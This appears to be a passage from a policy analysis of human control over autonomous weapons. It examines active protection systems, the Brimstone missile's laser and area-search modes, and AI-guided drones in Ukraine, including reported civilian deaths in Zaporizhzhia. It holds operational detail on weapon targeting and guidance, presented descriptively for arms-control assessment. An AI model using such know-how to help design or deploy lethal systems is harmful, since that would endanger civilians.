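Active protection systems, which defend armoured vehicles, are a useful test of whether the verdicts on Phalanx are consistent. They work much like a close-in gun, assessing an incoming object by its speed and path, but react far faster. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one fired from within 10 metres. The German company Rheinmetall makes a system that reacts in less than one millisecond.

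No person can approve or veto a shot at that speed. The vehicle's crew can shut the system down only before or after an attack. An assessor who insists on a usable veto must therefore reject active protection systems as well as the automatic Phalanx. An assessor who accepts active protection systems, which have no usable override, cannot fail the Phalanx merely because six seconds is too short, or pass it mainly because it has an override.

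The American definition of a supervised weapon has the same problem. It requires that operators be able to end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. Each shot from an active protection system is over before anyone knows about it, so the requirement makes sense for these systems only if "engagement" means the whole period during which the system is on.

Bode and Watts left active protection systems out of their catalogue to keep it focused, though they recommend studying them. Little public information is available about these systems. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting said that nobody had reported civilian casualties from the Israeli Trophy system, which had then been in use for five years. But many active protection systems use explosive rounds, which can injure people near the vehicle they protect. Boulanin and Verbruggen list the danger to civilians and friendly troops among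 the reasons the United States, a pioneer of the technology, had not fielded such a system by 2017.

If control depends on when and where people switch a weapon on, Trophy may be harder to justify than Phalanx. The speaker explained that crews normally leave Trophy on for a whole operation, such as a vehicle's journey, which may pass through empty country and then a crowded street. Wherever the vehicle is, Trophy fires only at munitions that would hit it, but the sensors do not check who is standing beside the vehicle. The crew therefore has to notice when the surroundings change and decide whether to leave Trophy on and risk harming bystanders, or turn it off and lose its protection.

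## Does a person choose the target of a Brimstone missile?

A pilot who fires a Brimstone is attacking and usually has a choice of targets, unlike a ship's crew defending against incoming missiles. The pilot may select a particular vehicle or set an area where the missile finds a vehicle itself.

Brimstone is a 50 kg missile carried by British Typhoon jets. According to CSIS, the Royal Air Force (RAF) put a radar-only version into service in 2005, a "dual-mode" version with an added laser seeker in 2008 and the longer-range Brimstone 2 in 2016. Because the versions differ, a judgement about human control over one may not apply to another.

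### Three modes and two kinds of launch

The manufacturer's datasheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023), lists three modes:

- Mode 1 is laser guidance, for static targets that reflect little or no radar. Someone points a laser at the target, and the missile steers towards the reflected light.
- Mode 2 combines the laser with the missile's own radar, for fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings.
- Mode 3 is "fire-and-forget" against several targets at once.

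In mode 1, a person chooses the target and keeps marking it while the missile flies. In mode 2, a person also chooses the vehicle, but holding a laser on it can be hard if it moves fast. CSIS explains that the missile can then switch to its radar, after which it must track the chosen vehicle by itself.

Mode 3 is harder to classify because "fire-and-forget" does not indicate who chose the target. CSIS describes two ways of launching the original radar-only missile, both fire-and-forget. In a direct launch, the pilot designates the target with the aircraft's targeting system before releasing the missile. In an indirect launch, the targets are out of the aircraft's sight, and the missile searches a preset "kill box" for vehicles. MBDA still advertises direct and indirect modes but does not explain in its datasheet how they relate to the three numbered modes.

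A briefing by an RAF squadron leader, Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, sets out what people decide before a radar-only missile starts its search. They give it a target position, the points where the search begins and ends, and a point at which it destroys itself if it has found nothing. They also choose one of three patterns:

- In a point attack, the missiles search the same small area.
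- In a column attack, three or six missiles each take a different vehicle in the line.
- In an area attack, between three and 12 missiles search different patches of ground around the target position.

A person chooses the target less exactly as the pattern widens. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a salvo at a line of enemy tanks, which resembles a column attack on vehicles that someone has already found. An area attack can be closer to the case they reject, which involves a stretch of road.

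### Does Brimstone have a human-in-the-loop mode?

In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen called the Dual-Mode Brimstone the only guided munition in operation with autonomy in target selection. They wrote that it operates in full autonomy once launched and has no human-in-the-loop mode. In the next sentence they added that an external laser can guide the missile, "providing control to the operator if needed". Both statements can be true only if the first describes just the fire-and-forget mode.

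The laser seeker was meant to put a person in the loop. Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile that arms RAF Typhoons*, a history on a British defence website, recounts that the RAF went into Iraq and Afghanistan without a small precision weapon that had a "man in the loop" and could satisfy strict rules of engagement. The Ministry of Defence signed a contract for the laser version in August 2007, and aircrew can select the guidance mode in the cockpit. Army Technology gives the same purpose for the upgrade. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), an earlier datasheet, advertised an "Operator-In-The-Loop capability", and the company's product page, *Precision Attack Weapon*, uses similar words. MBDA has an interest in advertising this, but its account agrees with the others.

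SIPRI's sources may explain part of the mistake. Its diagram of the "Dual-Mode Brimstone" shows a missile that flies to an area, searches it and attacks. SIPRI cites a 2003 RAF book as the diagram's source. The book came out four years before the dual-mode contract, so it must describe the radar-only version. CSIS cites the same page for the direct mode, in which the pilot designates the target, so even the radar-only missile did not always select its own target. But the book can't explain the whole mistake, because Boulanin and Verbruggen took the statement about the missing human-in-the-loop mode from an earlier Think Defence page.

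Boulanin and Verbruggen's word "only" is also doubtful, because they count torpedoes and sensor-fused munitions as guided munitions, and weapons of both kinds can find targets after launch. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting described the MU90, a torpedo that uses its own sensors to detect and attack a submarine once someone has fired it. Brimstone may well have been the only missile in service they knew of that could search an area for a type of target, but that claim is narrower than the one they made.

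### Which modes have armed forces used?

Britain wanted Brimstone for a war against massed Soviet tanks. According to Think Defence, the main concern was to keep aircrew alive by letting them fire from a distance and leave. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Lethal autonomous weapons* (2016) describes a weapon that pilots could fire in the general direction of the enemy and rely on to find tanks.

The RAF did not let Brimstone find its own targets over Syria and Iraq, although the missile could do so. CSIS counts 21 Brimstones fired in the two countries in November and December 2015. Unmanned Systems Technology reported that the rules of engagement there required crews to identify the target visually and lock on before launch. Crews therefore used laser guidance, and an operator stayed in control from the choice of target to impact. A government can change such rules without altering the missile.

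The RAF did use the radar-only version in Libya. On 15 September 2011, two Tornado jets fired 22 missiles at government armour near Sebha, in the desert 400 miles south of Tripoli. One jet fired 12 of them in a single salvo. Think Defence reports that the RAF had already detected a large concentration of armoured vehicles. So people chose the group of vehicles, and the missiles' software chose which vehicle each missile would hit. CSIS records seven or eight vehicles destroyed and no reported collateral damage.

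The draft treaty text uses the words "specific target or group of targets" to exclude some weapons from its definition. Sebha shows that whether a weapon is excluded can depend on what counts as a specific group. A concentration of tanks that a crew has located seems to count, unlike any tanks that happen to be inside a box.

Ukraine may have received the radar-only version too. In The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, called Brimstone the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the Ukraine war so far. He was describing this first variant, which experts believe Britain supplied, and said it can find and kill tanks or other vehicles in a "target grid" that its users assign. This variant has no laser seeker, so its users cannot use mode 1 instead.

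Bronk's account is good evidence of what the missile can do, but it does not show how Ukrainian soldiers choose the grid or what they know about it beforehand. Those details matter a great deal in Ukraine because both armies use Soviet-designed tanks. A match does not establish who owns the target, as with the Harpy's radar signals, so the users have to keep their own vehicles out of the grid.

Bronk also said that the missiles communicate with one another to avoid attacking the same vehicle twice. But in Mulholland's briefing, each missile takes a vehicle or a patch of ground according to its place in the release order, and a data link is listed among future improvements. Later missiles may have gained such a link, or Bronk may have been describing the effect of the preset rules. A crew could predict the results more easily if the missiles followed preset rules than if they reassigned targets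 among themselves in flight.

### The six questions, mode by mode

The table compares mode 1 with an indirect launch, in which the missile searches an area. Mode 2 and a direct fire-and-forget launch fall between these two, because a person chooses the vehicle but the missile follows it for some or all of the flight.

| Question | Laser mode | Area-search mode |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person fix the target type? | Yes, and a person also chooses the individual target | Yes, but the missile finds the individual vehicle |
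| Are there limits on area and duration? | Yes, a single marked spot and a short flight | Yes, a preset search area, a self-destruct point and a short flight |
| Does the user know what is likely to be there? | Usually, because someone has to observe the target to mark it | Only as well as earlier reconnaissance allows, since the crew may not see the area |
| Does the user understand how the weapon reacts? | Yes, it follows the reflected laser light | Partly, because users know the target type but may not know how often the software mistakes one vehicle for another |
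| Can someone stop it in time? | Probably, by moving the laser off the target, if there are enough seconds left | No, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen |
| Is someone answerable? | Yes, the person who marked the target and the person who ordered the attack | Yes, those who set the area and fired, though they may have known much less |

The missile's short flight is the strongest point in favour of the area-search mode. CSIS gives the first two versions a range of 8 to 20 kilometres. Brimstone flies faster than sound (about 0.34 kilometres per second), so it would cover 20 kilometres in under 59 seconds. In that time, a car at 30 mph would travel at most about half a mile, compared with 2.25 miles during the longest flight of a HARM anti-radiation missile and 75 miles during a Harpy's search. CSIS gives Brimstone 2 a range of up to 60 kilometres, which would raise the figures to about three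 minutes and 1.5 miles.

A check of the area made at launch therefore stays accurate for much more of the flight than it would with a Harpy. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the operator must assess whether friendly forces, civilians or civilian objects are at risk in the area, and program the missile accordingly. In an indirect launch, the crew have to do this for an area they cannot see.

The target profile is narrow if the missile works as reported. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a radar that produces detailed images and software that reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Bronk's phrase "or other vehicles" suggests a wider profile, which matters because it could include trucks driven by civilians. In laser mode the profile hardly matters, since a person can mark almost anything. CSIS lists an attack in Libya on a pick-up truck carrying a large rocket pod. A person could see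 the rockets, but software that recognises only armoured vehicles would presumably have ignored the truck.

Trials show the missile is accurate, but they provide less evidence of how often it misidentifies targets. Mulholland reports 21 hits from 22 missiles in the RAF's 2005 evaluation, and Think Defence reports 30 from 31 in tests that October. A hit means the missile struck the target the testers intended. To judge the area-search mode, an assessor would also need to know how often the missile would attack a bus or an ambulance when no tank is nearby.

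Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) criticised the British Ministry of Defence for not explaining, in a 2011 doctrine note, how specific the signs of a valid target must be or how tightly people must control the setting. The paper quotes the note, which named Brimstone as a source of useful data and judged that some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" where targets are easy to distinguish and there is little clutter. The ministry doubted that this would help much in cities or crowded coastal waters.

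That objection applies to Brimstone's search area. Mulholland's briefing shows that people set the area's boundaries, but neither the briefing nor the passages Article 36 quotes give a rule for when the area is too large or too poorly known. Article 36 did not grade the missile. In a press release from the same month, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), the group wrote that weapons already in use make "the final choice of target" and warned against combining this with greater freedom of movement.

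According to Article 36's paper, a single attack may include several objects, but human control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need their own timely consideration. By that test, the Sebha salvo probably counts as one attack, because the vehicles were together in the desert. Twelve missiles searching separate areas of a populated district would be much harder to defend as one attack, since different people could be in each area.

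### What "autonomous" means to a missile engineer

Descriptions of Brimstone use the word "autonomous" freely, so they are easy to misread. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain in a footnote that the missile industry sometimes calls a weapon autonomous if it reaches its target without outside guidance, even when a person assigned that target beforehand. In arms control, the word usually means that the weapon also selects the target.

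Mulholland's slides put "Autonomous / Fire and Forget" on one line, as if the terms were interchangeable. They nearly are for a pilot, who can turn for home after firing in either case. But a Brimstone fired at a tank the pilot has designated is autonomous only in the engineer's sense that it guides itself after launch, while one that searches a kill box also selects its own target.

CSIS uses "autonomous" in two senses on a single page. It refers to "autonomous capabilities" when the missile searches an area for vehicles. It also describes a test in which Brimstone 2 acquired a moving target by laser, then switched to its "autonomous" radar for the last part of the flight. Somebody had already chosen the target in that test, so an assessor who counted every use of "autonomous" in such descriptions would overstate how often Brimstone selects a target itself.

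The word "select" is similarly hard to apply. At the ICRC's meeting, Heather Roff presented her survey of more than 230 missiles and bombs and argued that "detection" might better describe what current weapons do. She pointed out that a human has chosen the target when a laser marks an object, and has chosen the place when a missile flies to set coordinates. Her survey left out British weapons, but the distinction fits Brimstone well, since a human clearly chooses the target in laser mode.

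Roff's preference for the word "detection" is less convincing for the area-search mode. The word is accurate because the missile only compares what its radar picks up with a stored profile. But if there are five tanks in the area and one missile, that comparison also determines which crew the missile kills. Roff acknowledged that some anti-ship missiles select among several identified ships, apparently by following preset priorities.

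Ajey Lele, a retired group captain who spoke at the same meeting, went further and denied that missiles choose targets at all, arguing that a machine cannot start a conflict unless people have programmed it to. This is true, but starting a conflict is a far stricter test of choosing targets than the one used in the arms control debate. He also expected that a missile launched without exact knowledge of its target would get confused and run out of fuel. Brimstone's designers made the missile destroy itself if its search fails, and the salvo at Sebha suggests that the search can succeed.

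### Missiles that recognise ships and learned images

Boulanin and Verbruggen put two other missiles in the same small group as Brimstone. One is the Norwegian Naval Strike Missile, with its air-launched relative, the Joint Strike Missile. Its operators use photographs of ships to build silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models, which they store in a target library. The missile flies to an assigned area and uses an infrared seeker to work out the class of the ships there. It then applies criteria the operator set beforehand, such as the zones in which it may attack.

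The manufacturer, Kongsberg, puts the probability of accidentally attacking a civilian ship at close to zero. The claim is plausible because a warship looks very different from a ferry, but it comes from the seller. It also covers only one kind of mistake, since recognising a ship's class would not distinguish a neutral frigate from an enemy one of the same class.

The second is the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM). The ICRC's report of Roff's talk gives the missile, then still in development, as an example of high autonomy because it flies to a location and then uses its own sensors to determine its target. Boulanin and Verbruggen found too few details to analyse LRASM. They could not establish exactly how operators share control with either anti-ship missile, so a grade for either would be largely guesswork.

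The SPICE-250, the Israeli munition behind Sari's hypothetical search mission, recognises targets differently. Its manufacturer, Rafael, says it uses deep learning, in which software learns from examples what a type of target looks like. In the standard use that Rafael describes, the pilot still selects the target type and allocates a particular target to each weapon. If the weapon cannot find that target, the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether it may attack something else. Rafael has mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. As with Brimstone, the user can change how much of the choice is left to the weapon.

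Sari's hypothetical mission goes beyond this standard use because nobody assigns individual targets. The machine then has to do more of the target verification than a Harpy does, largely because it uses learned visual features as a proxy for military status, so verification is only as reliable as the link between the two. Sari adds that if the software adjusts its own target profiles or its threshold for a match, it starts to change the category that a person approved.

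The weakness of such stand-ins also affects Brimstone and the Naval Strike Missile, but less severely. The shape of an armoured vehicle is a stand-in for military status, and it can mislead because some armies build ambulances on the hulls of troop carriers. These missiles differ from deep-learning systems in how far people can check the stand-in. Naval Strike Missile operators build the ship models themselves and can inspect them. Users of a deep-learning system can examine the training images and test results, but they may not be able to tell which features the software relies on. If it has learned to associate tanks with muddy tracks, for example, they may not find out until it mistakes a tractor for a tank.

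The risk that software changes an approved target category depends on when the software learns. According to Rafael, the SPICE-250 learns the characteristics of its targets before the strike, which would let people test the finished profile before firing the weapon. If the software kept learning in flight, nobody could have tested the profile it finally used.

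## How much human control is left in drones that guide themselves to the target in Ukraine?

Small attack drones in the Ukraine war also use software trained on images, but a pilot still flies most of them by radio, watching video from the drone's camera. Some finish the flight by themselves. By the time the software takes over, the pilot may have marked a target, approved one the software proposed, or had no part in choosing it. News reports tend to call all of these drones "autonomous".

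### Why jamming led both sides to automatic guidance

Both armies use jammers, which drown out the radio signals between a pilot and a drone. Portable jammers with a range of a few hundred metres often protect a single valuable vehicle or gun, so pilots tend to lose contact during the final approach, when steering matters most. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, also lists problems other than jamming: hills and buildings block the signal, the picture can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and moving vehicles are hard to hit with manual steering.

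Automatic terminal guidance helps with all of these problems. The pilot confirms the target while the radio still works, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Breaking Defense (2025) put that distance at 100 to 1,000 metres. Many newer systems switch to autonomous functions when jammed and stay on their target, according to NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, which carries an Associated Press interview with the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre.

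Frontline operators told CSIS that most small, cheap drones succeed on 10 to 15 per cent of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50 per cent. The study's summary gives success rates of 10 to 20 per cent for manual guidance and 70 to 80 per cent for automatic guidance. At those rates, an attacker needs an average of five to ten manually guided drones for one hit, but fewer than one and a half automatically guided ones. The rates come from interviews, not controlled trials, and some of the people interviewed sell guidance systems. A mission counts as a success if the drone strikes within a reasonable distance of the target. Even a much smaller improvement would make the technology very attractive to an army short of soldiers.

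Jamming does not force an army to give up control, though. Both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal to jam and keeps a person in control until impact. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* reported that these simpler drones dominated the battlefield while commanders waited for AI systems to improve. There is still demand for automatic guidance, because a cable has a fixed length and doesn't help a tired or clumsy pilot.

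### Following, suggesting and searching

Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any uncrewed vehicle, or for one with a basic automatic function. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. The attack was uncrewed but not autonomous, because people operated all the machines remotely.

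Following a marked target is the simplest of the three functions that reports often treat as one. With VGI-9, a Ukrainian guidance system, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. Software then follows the target and steers the drone into it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that works similarly. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot picked out a moving truck and flipped a switch, and the software took over.

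Other software suggests targets by marking objects it recognises in the picture, and a person decides whether to attack them. ZIR, another Ukrainian system, detects objects from about a kilometre away. The types it detects include infantry, civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. Armies also use such software away from individual drones. Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*.

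The third function is free search. People set the target types and the area, and the software then finds and attacks a target without anyone approving it. The Harpy attacks radars this way, and Brimstone's area-search mode attacks vehicles. Small drones can now search for a wider range of objects.

A description of a drone can leave unclear whether it has terminal guidance or free search. *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, describes the Bumblebee, a drone made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said that its AI helps to distinguish a particular target, locks on and guides the drone to it, with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" might mean that the drone carries on after the pilot has approved a target, which would be ordinary terminal guidance, or that nobody approves one, which would be free search.

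### What each side was using by late 2026

Automatic guidance was rare in 2024. Breaking Defense reported that Ukraine contracted for nearly two million drones that year, of which only 10,000, or about 0.5 per cent, definitely used AI guidance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither side was using AI drones at scale by early June 2025.

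Danylo Tsvok, the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre, said in The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) that more than 70 AI and computer vision systems were in use at the front by August 2026. This figure counts types of system, not drones, and does not show how many of them guide weapons. The same article reports that Ukrainian drones such as the Hornet, Darts and RAM-2X lock onto targets automatically and strike supply lines more than 100 kilometres away. But pilots still flew most drones in June 2026, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026).

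There is less evidence of free search. The earliest claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, who told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had sent ten small drones towards Russian positions with no link to a pilot and no video. He said people later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence that such an attack has killed soldiers.

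CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concluded in 2026 that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian analysts who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but no equipment for an operator to control the drone. Its absence is strong evidence that nobody approved the target during the flight, but not proof that software chose it, because a drone without a radio could also fly to fixed coordinates. CSIS's case therefore depends on the computer and on reports that V2Us selected targets independently in battle.

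The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians near a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, in which Ukrainian specialists said that the drones, a cheap Russian type called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas. The drone that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The specialists also read unencrypted code showing which kinds of target the software was trained to attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two Molniyas, but the published article does not show the one that killed the civilians.

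Ukraine says that Russia has tested these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says Ukraine is also testing software that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza reports that until now both sides have used machine vision at scale only to lock onto a target after an operator has chosen it.

A Ukrainian drone developer told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had the capability for fully autonomous weapons but did not use it widely. Later evidence fits what he said better than the claim, still made in some accounts, that such weapons do not exist. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew that conclusion from more than a dozen interviews, including his, before the Zaporizhzhia attack. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*,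 wrote in September that a battlefield dominated by such drones had not arrived, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

| System | Function reported | Who reports it | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGI-9 (Ukraine) | Follows a marked target | Manufacturers interviewed by CSIS | "One of the most widely used" guidance systems, with no number |
| The Fourth Law's module (Ukraine) | Follows a marked target | The company, in a demonstration for CSIS | In serial production, with dozens of drone makers using it |
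| Hornet, Darts, RAM-2X (Ukraine) | Lock on for the final approach | The Strategist | A continuing campaign against supply lines, with no number |
| ZIR (Ukraine) | Detects targets and locks on | CSIS, in a profile of the company | No number |
| Bumblebee (Ukraine) | Recognises, locks on and strikes, but who approves the target is unclear | Khartiia brigade soldiers, in LB.ua | In use by at least one brigade |
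| Lancet-3 (Russia) | Unclear, though it reportedly uses some AI | Bode and Watts | No number |
| Geran Seeker and newer Molniya (Russia) | Recognise targets and guide themselves in the final approach | Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist, in The Strategist | "Extensively", with no number |
| Molniya without an antenna (Russia) | Free search around a chosen place | Ukrainian officials and specialists, in Meduza | Waves of attacks on one city, described as tests |
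| V2U (Russia) | Free search, "likely" | CSIS, from Ukrainian technical analysis | Used in combat, with no number |
| Ukrainian "Terminator" drones | Free search | Kokhanovskyy, in UNITED24 Media | Ten drones in one test |

The two rows for the Molniya show that drones with the same name can function differently. The version Beskrestnov describes uses other drones to relay its signal, so a person could in principle supervise it. The drones examined in Zaporizhzhia had no communication link.

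### What a pilot can still do after marking a target

While the radio link works, a VGI-9 pilot can make small corrections after locking on, for example to steer towards the weaker armour on a tank. If the link fails, the pilot cannot intervene. CSIS writes in general terms that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions, but does not mention a command to cancel the attack in its description of VGI-9.

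When a pilot loses contact, a drone that depends on the pilot usually crashes and the attack ends, but a drone that automatically follows a marked target completes the attack. Jamming used to be an accidental safeguard for anyone near the target, although it never gave the attacker more control.

How much this matters depends on how long the drone guides itself. The table assumes a speed of 80 km/h for drones that follow a marked target, because CSIS reports that VGI-9 can hit vehicles moving that fast. A faster drone would guide itself for less time. ZIR can reportedly operate by itself up to three kilometres away. *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons*, a Trench Art newsletter article, reports that the V2U can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h.

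| Flight without a pilot | Time | Distance a car covers in that time at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 4.5 seconds | 60 metres |
| 1,000 metres | 45 seconds | 600 metres |
| 3 kilometres (ZIR's reported limit) | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 1.8 kilometres |
| A full V2U flight | 1 hour | 48 kilometres |

A drone that follows a marked target for the last kilometre flies on its own for slightly less time than an early Brimstone fired from its maximum range. The drone's pilot has also just seen the target on video, while a Brimstone crew using the area-search mode may not see the search area at all. On this measure, the drone's pilot has more control.

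Surrender is a harder problem, because a soldier can drop his weapon and raise both hands in a second or two, and the law protects him from that moment. A pilot flying by hand might see the gesture and turn away. If the link has failed, nobody is watching, and the software continues to follow the same figure. CSIS describes nothing in these guidance systems that recognises surrender. Its study opens with the account of a captured Russian soldier who said he saw drones on the battlefield but no Ukrainian soldiers until he gave himself up. For someone in his position, signalling to a drone's camera may be the only way to surrender.

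Older weapons cannot recognise surrender either. Nobody can recall a bullet or an artillery shell, and a drone that flies itself for five seconds is not very different. The comparison weakens as the flight gets longer. In two minutes a soldier can notice the drone, understand the danger and give up, but nobody has a way to respond to the surrender. The problem is also less severe when the pilot has marked an uncrewed gun or an empty truck rather than a person.

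A drone can lock onto the wrong object in two ways. The pilot may mark the wrong thing, perhaps because the picture is poor or the enemy has put out an inflatable tank. Pilots who steer by hand make this mistake too, but they can correct it until impact. The software could also lose a correctly marked target and continue towards something else. CSIS lists difficulty tracking fast-moving or camouflaged targets among the technology's current limits.

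Losing a marked target is more troubling for human control than marking the wrong one, because the drone could then strike something nobody had chosen. On a busy road, it could hit a nearby civilian car with a similar shape. In Sari's terms, the pilot would have judged the target correctly, but the software would have failed at individuation.

### Is approving a suggested target a real decision?

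When software suggests a target, a person can reject a mistake before the attack, and may need to do so often. CEPA reports that trees can confuse the algorithms and that the software sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check what it has locked onto.

That check depends on how well the pilot can see the target. Software that detects a vehicle from a kilometre away may mark something the pilot cannot make out. At 80 km/h, the pilot could keep flying and get a much better look within half a minute. Jamming discourages this, because the drone may enter the jammed area before the pilot has approved anything. It is therefore safest to hand over control before the jamming starts, but the target is then still far away and hard to see, so the pilot's approval may be little better than a guess.

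The number of suggestions also matters. If the Avengers platform identifies 12,000 enemy assets a week, it produces a suggestion about every 50 seconds, day and night. One person could not investigate each one properly, though many people along a 1,200-kilometre front might. An assessor would need to know how many suggestions each person checks and how long they take, which the published figure does not show.

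Tsvok told The Strategist that another Ukrainian tool, which analyses battlefield video, detects about 70 per cent of enemy hardware and takes around 2.2 seconds to find a target. The 70 per cent figure does not measure how often the tool marks something that isn't enemy hardware, which matters more to a civilian driver than how often it misses a target.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine. The Patriot shootdowns showed that this pressure is real, but his conclusion is too strong. A pilot still exercises useful judgement by recognising that the software has marked a puddle as a vehicle. Whether pilots can do this reliably depends on the quality of the picture, the time they have and the number of suggestions, all of which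 an army can change.

Tsvok expects the time for human approval to shrink. He told Reuters that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions, but that AI could eventually act faster than people, whose involvement would then slow decisions down. An army that accepts this reasoning will tend to make approval a formality long before it stops requiring it.

### Free search among people and ordinary vehicles

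The Harpy's strongest feature is its narrow target profile, which a drone that searches for people or vehicles by their appearance lacks. Unlike a hostile radar, a car becomes a lawful target only if someone is using it for a military purpose, and an image of the car alone cannot establish that. ZIR can recognise civilian cars and minivans, presumably because soldiers also drive them. CSIS does not report that anyone lets ZIR attack these objects without approval, although the company aims to build a drone that can find and engage targets by itself.

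People are even harder to classify. Software that recognises "infantry" would have to distinguish a fighting soldier from a medic, a wounded soldier or one who is surrendering. Some of these differences depend on what the person is doing at that moment, and others may not be visible from above.

Users can compensate for a broad target profile by restricting the weapon to a small area they know well. Describing the drones in the 2024 test, Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that "Everything it sees will be killed". If that is accurate, the users' control lay almost entirely in choosing where and when to send the drones. They might have known that no civilians remained around the Russian positions, much as a Harpy user might know that a desert is empty. But an area without civilians can still contain wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are most likely to be where the fighting is. Restricting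 the area is therefore a much better safeguard for a weapon that attacks radars than for one that attacks people.

In the Zaporizhzhia attack, operators had directed the drone to a particular petrol station, and its software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

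Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That description is fair, because nobody could supervise the drone's final approach. But people had already made the most important choice when they sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. By the reasoning that Amoroso and Tamburrini apply to a salvo at a line of tanks, the operators chose the petrol station as the target, and the software chose only which part of it to hit.

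If the station had no military use, attacking it would have been unlawful even with a human pilot. But a pilot might have seen the building in the way, or the people beside it, and turned the drone away. Without a link, nobody could do that, though whoever chose the station is still to blame for that choice, even if software guided the drone.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. CSIS had already mentioned civilian casualties in its analysis of the V2U. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if the earlier deaths were less well documented.

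### The six questions, function by function

| Question | Following a marked target | Suggesting targets for approval | Free search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person fix the target type? | Yes, and the pilot also chooses the individual target | Yes, and the pilot accepts or rejects the individual target | Yes, but the software finds the individual target |
| Are there limits on area and duration? | Yes, often less than a minute of flight alone | The same once the pilot has approved the target | They depend on the mission, and a V2U can reportedly fly for an hour |
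| Does the user know what is likely to be there? | Usually, as far as the video shows | Only if the pilot can see the object and its surroundings clearly | Only from earlier reconnaissance |
| Does the user understand how the weapon reacts? | Mostly, but users may not know when it will lose its target | Partly, since users need to know what the software confuses with a target | Doubtful if it uses learned images in unfamiliar surroundings |
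| Can someone stop it in time? | Perhaps while the link works, but not after it fails | Yes, by refusing approval, but afterwards only while the link works | No, if the drone has no link |
| Is someone answerable? | Yes, the pilot and the commander | Yes, though the pilot may have had little time to judge | Yes, those who set the search and launched the drone, though they may have known little about the target |

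CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes, and often in less than a day. Such short training is a military advantage. Half an hour may well be enough to learn how to mark a truck, but it is unlikely to be enough to learn when the software might lose the truck and steer towards something else. Horowitz and Scharre require proper training as well as an informed decision, so a pilot who knows how to operate the drone might still not meet their standard.

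### Is it just another homing missile?

Several of the assessors' standards treat a drone that guides itself to a marked target much like an older fire-and-forget missile. Such a drone would count as semi-autonomous under the US directive, and Horowitz and Scharre would accept it if trained operators understood it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would put it at level 1, their strictest level of human control. None of these standards requires the pilot to be able to recall the drone.

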